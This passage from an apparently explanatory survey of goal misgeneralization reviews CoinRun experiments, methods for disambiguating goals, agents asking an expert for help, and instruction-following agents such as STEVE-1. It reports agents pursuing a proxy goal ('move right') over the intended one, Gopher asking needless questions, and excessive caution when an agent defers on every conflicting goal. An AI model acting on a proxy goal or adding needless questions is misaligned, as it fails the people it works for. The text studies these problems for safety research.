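Armstrong and colleagues stress that the agent gets no reward information in the new environment. The game provides none, but the person's choice between the two candidates gives one bit of information about the reward, which is enough to decide between them. The new levels distinguish the two goals, the person chooses the right one, and the agent then trains on counterexamples with a reward close to the true one. ACE therefore fits the prediction, and it needs only a single human judgement instead of a reward in every new level.

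The prudent agent's gain of about six percentage points is more interesting because nobody labelled the levels in which the coin and the right end were in different places. Averaging the two rewards gives the agent half a point for the coin, half for the right end and a full point for both. Since taking the coin ends the level, an agent can get both only by going to the end first and then coming back. That may partly explain why the prudent agent took fewer coins than the agent with the chosen reward. Where two goals can't both be satisfied, averaging their rewards would give the agent no reason to favour the intended one.

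Some of the improvement could also come from practice, since the standard agent didn't get another 100,000 steps in the test levels. Training an agent there with the true reward would show how much was achievable, and whether the agent fails the remaining 28% of levels because it dies or because it still pursues the proxy. The method works only if the intended goal is among ACE's candidates, and because ACE is proprietary, others can't easily check how it generates them.

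Research on image classifiers shows more clearly how much depends on the unlabelled data. Lee and colleagues developed DivDis, which trains several classifiers on the same labelled images, pushes them to differ on unlabelled ones and then uses a few labels to choose between them. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares DivDis with a similar method, D-BAT. In one task, every example joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. In the labelled examples, 0 always appears with a car and 1 with a truck, so a classifier can ignore the photograph.

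Let r be the share of unlabelled examples that keep this pairing, so 1 − r resembles α, except that the examples have no labels. D-BAT did best at r = 0, because it makes the second classifier disagree with the first on every unlabelled example, which is correct only if the digit always indicates the wrong class. DivDis did best at r = 0.5, because it makes the classifiers' outputs statistically independent, so with two equally common classes they agree half the time. Away from these values, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. As r approached 1, both methods fell to chance, because a classifier that disagreed with the digit then also disagreed with the photograph. Training more than two classifiers did not meaningfully improve accuracy.

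A designer who collects unlabelled levels therefore needs some in which the goals require different behaviour. ACE had plenty, because the coin's position was random in all 50 of its levels. If the coin had been out of place in only 1% of levels, a sample of 50 would have contained no such level about 61% of the time.

### An expert at test time

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, left the CoinRun agent's training unchanged but let it ask an expert for help during the test. The expert was a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins, which provided the counterexamples missing from the first agent's training. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose the first agent's action for that step. The first agent learned nothing from these actions and kept its proxy, so the method depends on it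 asking at the right moments every time.

Five of the rules for asking for help used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. Under one rule, for example, the agent asked for help when its most likely action had a probability below a threshold. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from the agent's behaviour in training and ran each experiment on 1,000 test levels. All five rules performed about equally well, and better than no help. But the agent mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, and rarely when it came to a coin in the middle of the level.

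Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, Deep SVDD. It trains a network to map familiar observations close to a central point, and uses distance from that point to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. With the screen image as input, the detector barely improved on the uncertainty rules. It did better with features from the agent's own network, but the researchers found no correlation between its requests and the coin's appearance.

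Asking at random did as well as the detectors and significantly better than the uncertainty rules when each got help on the same share of steps. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests bring help early in the level. An agent that asks on 10% of steps has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one expert action in the 20 steps before it reaches the coin, even if it notices nothing unusual.

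### Why a misplaced coin looks familiar

The agent has seen coins and platforms throughout training, so when a coin appears in the middle of a level, only the combination is new. The coin also covers few pixels, so an image with a misplaced coin differs little from an ordinary one. Trinh and colleagues suggest this as one reason the detector did poorly with screen images.

The agent's uncertainty is also misleading because it comes after the mistake. Moving right was nearly always correct in training, so the agent does it confidently whether or not there is a coin nearby. An agent that has settled on a proxy has no second goal competing with it. The agent becomes uncertain at the wall without a coin, which is a less familiar situation because in training the level ended when it took the coin there.

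Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the agent's network represents the coin. They trained two more systems directly on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. One received the screen image and called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and on none when it was absent. The other received only features from the agent's network. It called the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, and tended to call near ledges. Trinh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agent's features don't capture the coin's existence. If a network produces the same features with and without a coin, a system that relies only on those features can't detect that the coin is missing.

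The evidence is indirect because many coins were on ledges, so asking near ledges was a good strategy even for a system that could have found the coin in the features. Training a simple classifier to detect the coin from the features would test the explanation more directly. Both systems did far better than every other rule, and even better than the expert playing alone, so well-timed requests can help a great deal. However, the systems learned when to ask by training on counterexamples, which a designer in this situation doesn't have.

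*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same team, covers more games and compares 23 methods in 19 environments. No method came first in more than three, and asking for help at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Simple confidence scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10. The study is less informative about goals than the earlier one, because its version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels rather than the coin's position. The agent therefore probably needs help with jumping and dodging more than with its goal.

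Danesh and colleagues choose thresholds by simulating the test in the training levels. The trained agent stands in for the expert, and a weaker agent, trained on fewer levels, stands in for the agent that needs help. At α = 0, this simulation can reveal a lack of skill but not a wrong goal, because the intended goal and the wrong one call for the same behavior in all of those levels.

Theoretical work on asking for help has a similar difficulty. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Under standard assumptions, the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually needs less help, even when some errors are irreparable. The theory measures familiarity by a distance between states and assumes that knowledge transfers less reliably as the distance grows. If distance is the number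 of changed pixels, two CoinRun screens that differ only in the coin's position are close together, yet they can require opposite actions. A useful distance would have to treat a change in the coin's position as large, and choosing such a distance already requires some idea of what matters to the goal.

### Goals in words

Stating the goal in language looks like a direct way to settle the ambiguity. Starace's master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023), pursues this idea. The same rewards can fit several tasks because each reward is only a number, and a sentence can describe a task in more detail. The code's entry on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, includes demonstrations of an agent with instructions such as "go to the key" and "turn on the light bulb".

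An agent given instructions still has to learn what the words refer to. Suppose it receives the instruction "get the coin" only in levels where the coin is at the right end. The phrase could then equally mean "go right", so the instruction is as ambiguous as the reward. Training on other tasks, with coins in various places, can separate the two meanings. A language model that has learned from text about coins could also supply some of this knowledge. In both cases, the evidence that separates the goals comes from outside the original task. To test whether an agent has learned the intended meaning, one would need to keep the named object in a single location throughout training and then move it, rather than only show that the agent follows instructions.

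Systems that take their goals from prompts can also get them wrong. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, the model Gopher asked needless questions despite a written instruction that covered the case. *STEVE-1* (2023) describes an agent that follows instructions in the video game Minecraft. After a video prompt of someone punching a cow, the agent may run to the nearest animal and punch that instead. The paper relates this mistake to goal misgeneralization, but also notes that similar behavior is useful when the requested task is impossible.

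Such mistakes became less common with scale. When asked to look up and punch a tree for wood, a version trained on less data often looked up and punched empty air, while one trained on more data first walked to a tree. The extra data may have contained more situations that distinguish the two behaviours, or it may have improved the agent's skills in general. *STEVE-1* leaves measuring the relationship to future work.

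### Keeping every goal that fits the data

Shah and colleagues propose that a system keep all the goals that fit its training data and defer to a person when those goals call for different actions. In a CoinRun level with the coin halfway along, "get the coin" and "move right" call for the same actions until the agent is close to the coin. The agent would then ask a person what to do, just before the point where an ordinary agent runs past the coin. It would ask even though the coin and platforms are familiar, because it responds to conflicts between goals rather than to unfamiliar images. For the same reason, it wouldn't ask in a level with a strange background if every goal still called for jumping over the same pit.

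The drawback is excessive caution, because a great many goals fit any set of training data. An agent that kept "collect the coin unless the sky is green" as a possible goal, for example, would have to ask the first time the sky turned green. Suppose 20 features of the levels stayed fixed in training, and each has an independent 5% chance of being different in a new level. If the agent keeps one such goal for each feature, it will have some reason to ask in 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of new levels.

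Every answer is a labelled counterexample, so the agent can discard the goals it rules out and ask less often. If one answer settled each feature, 20 answers would be enough. Outside a toy example, there is no short list of features, and new ones keep turning up. A designer could reduce the number of questions by keeping only plausible goals, at the risk of leaving out the intended one. ACE is an extreme case, with two candidates and one question. Its prudent version never asks, which spares the person the work of answering but leaves the agent without the information an answer would give.

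*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) studies a related trade-off in theory. Its agent can hand control to a mentor policy, and raising one parameter makes the agent more conservative by letting more complex conditions trigger a handover. The paper proves that the agent will hand over control the first time a catastrophic event occurs, if a simple enough condition describes that event. Running past a coin is unlikely to count as a catastrophe, so the guarantee limits the damage from a wrong goal but doesn't correct the goal. The guarantee also requires that the mentors never cause such events, and the agent is not computable, so any working version would be an approximation.
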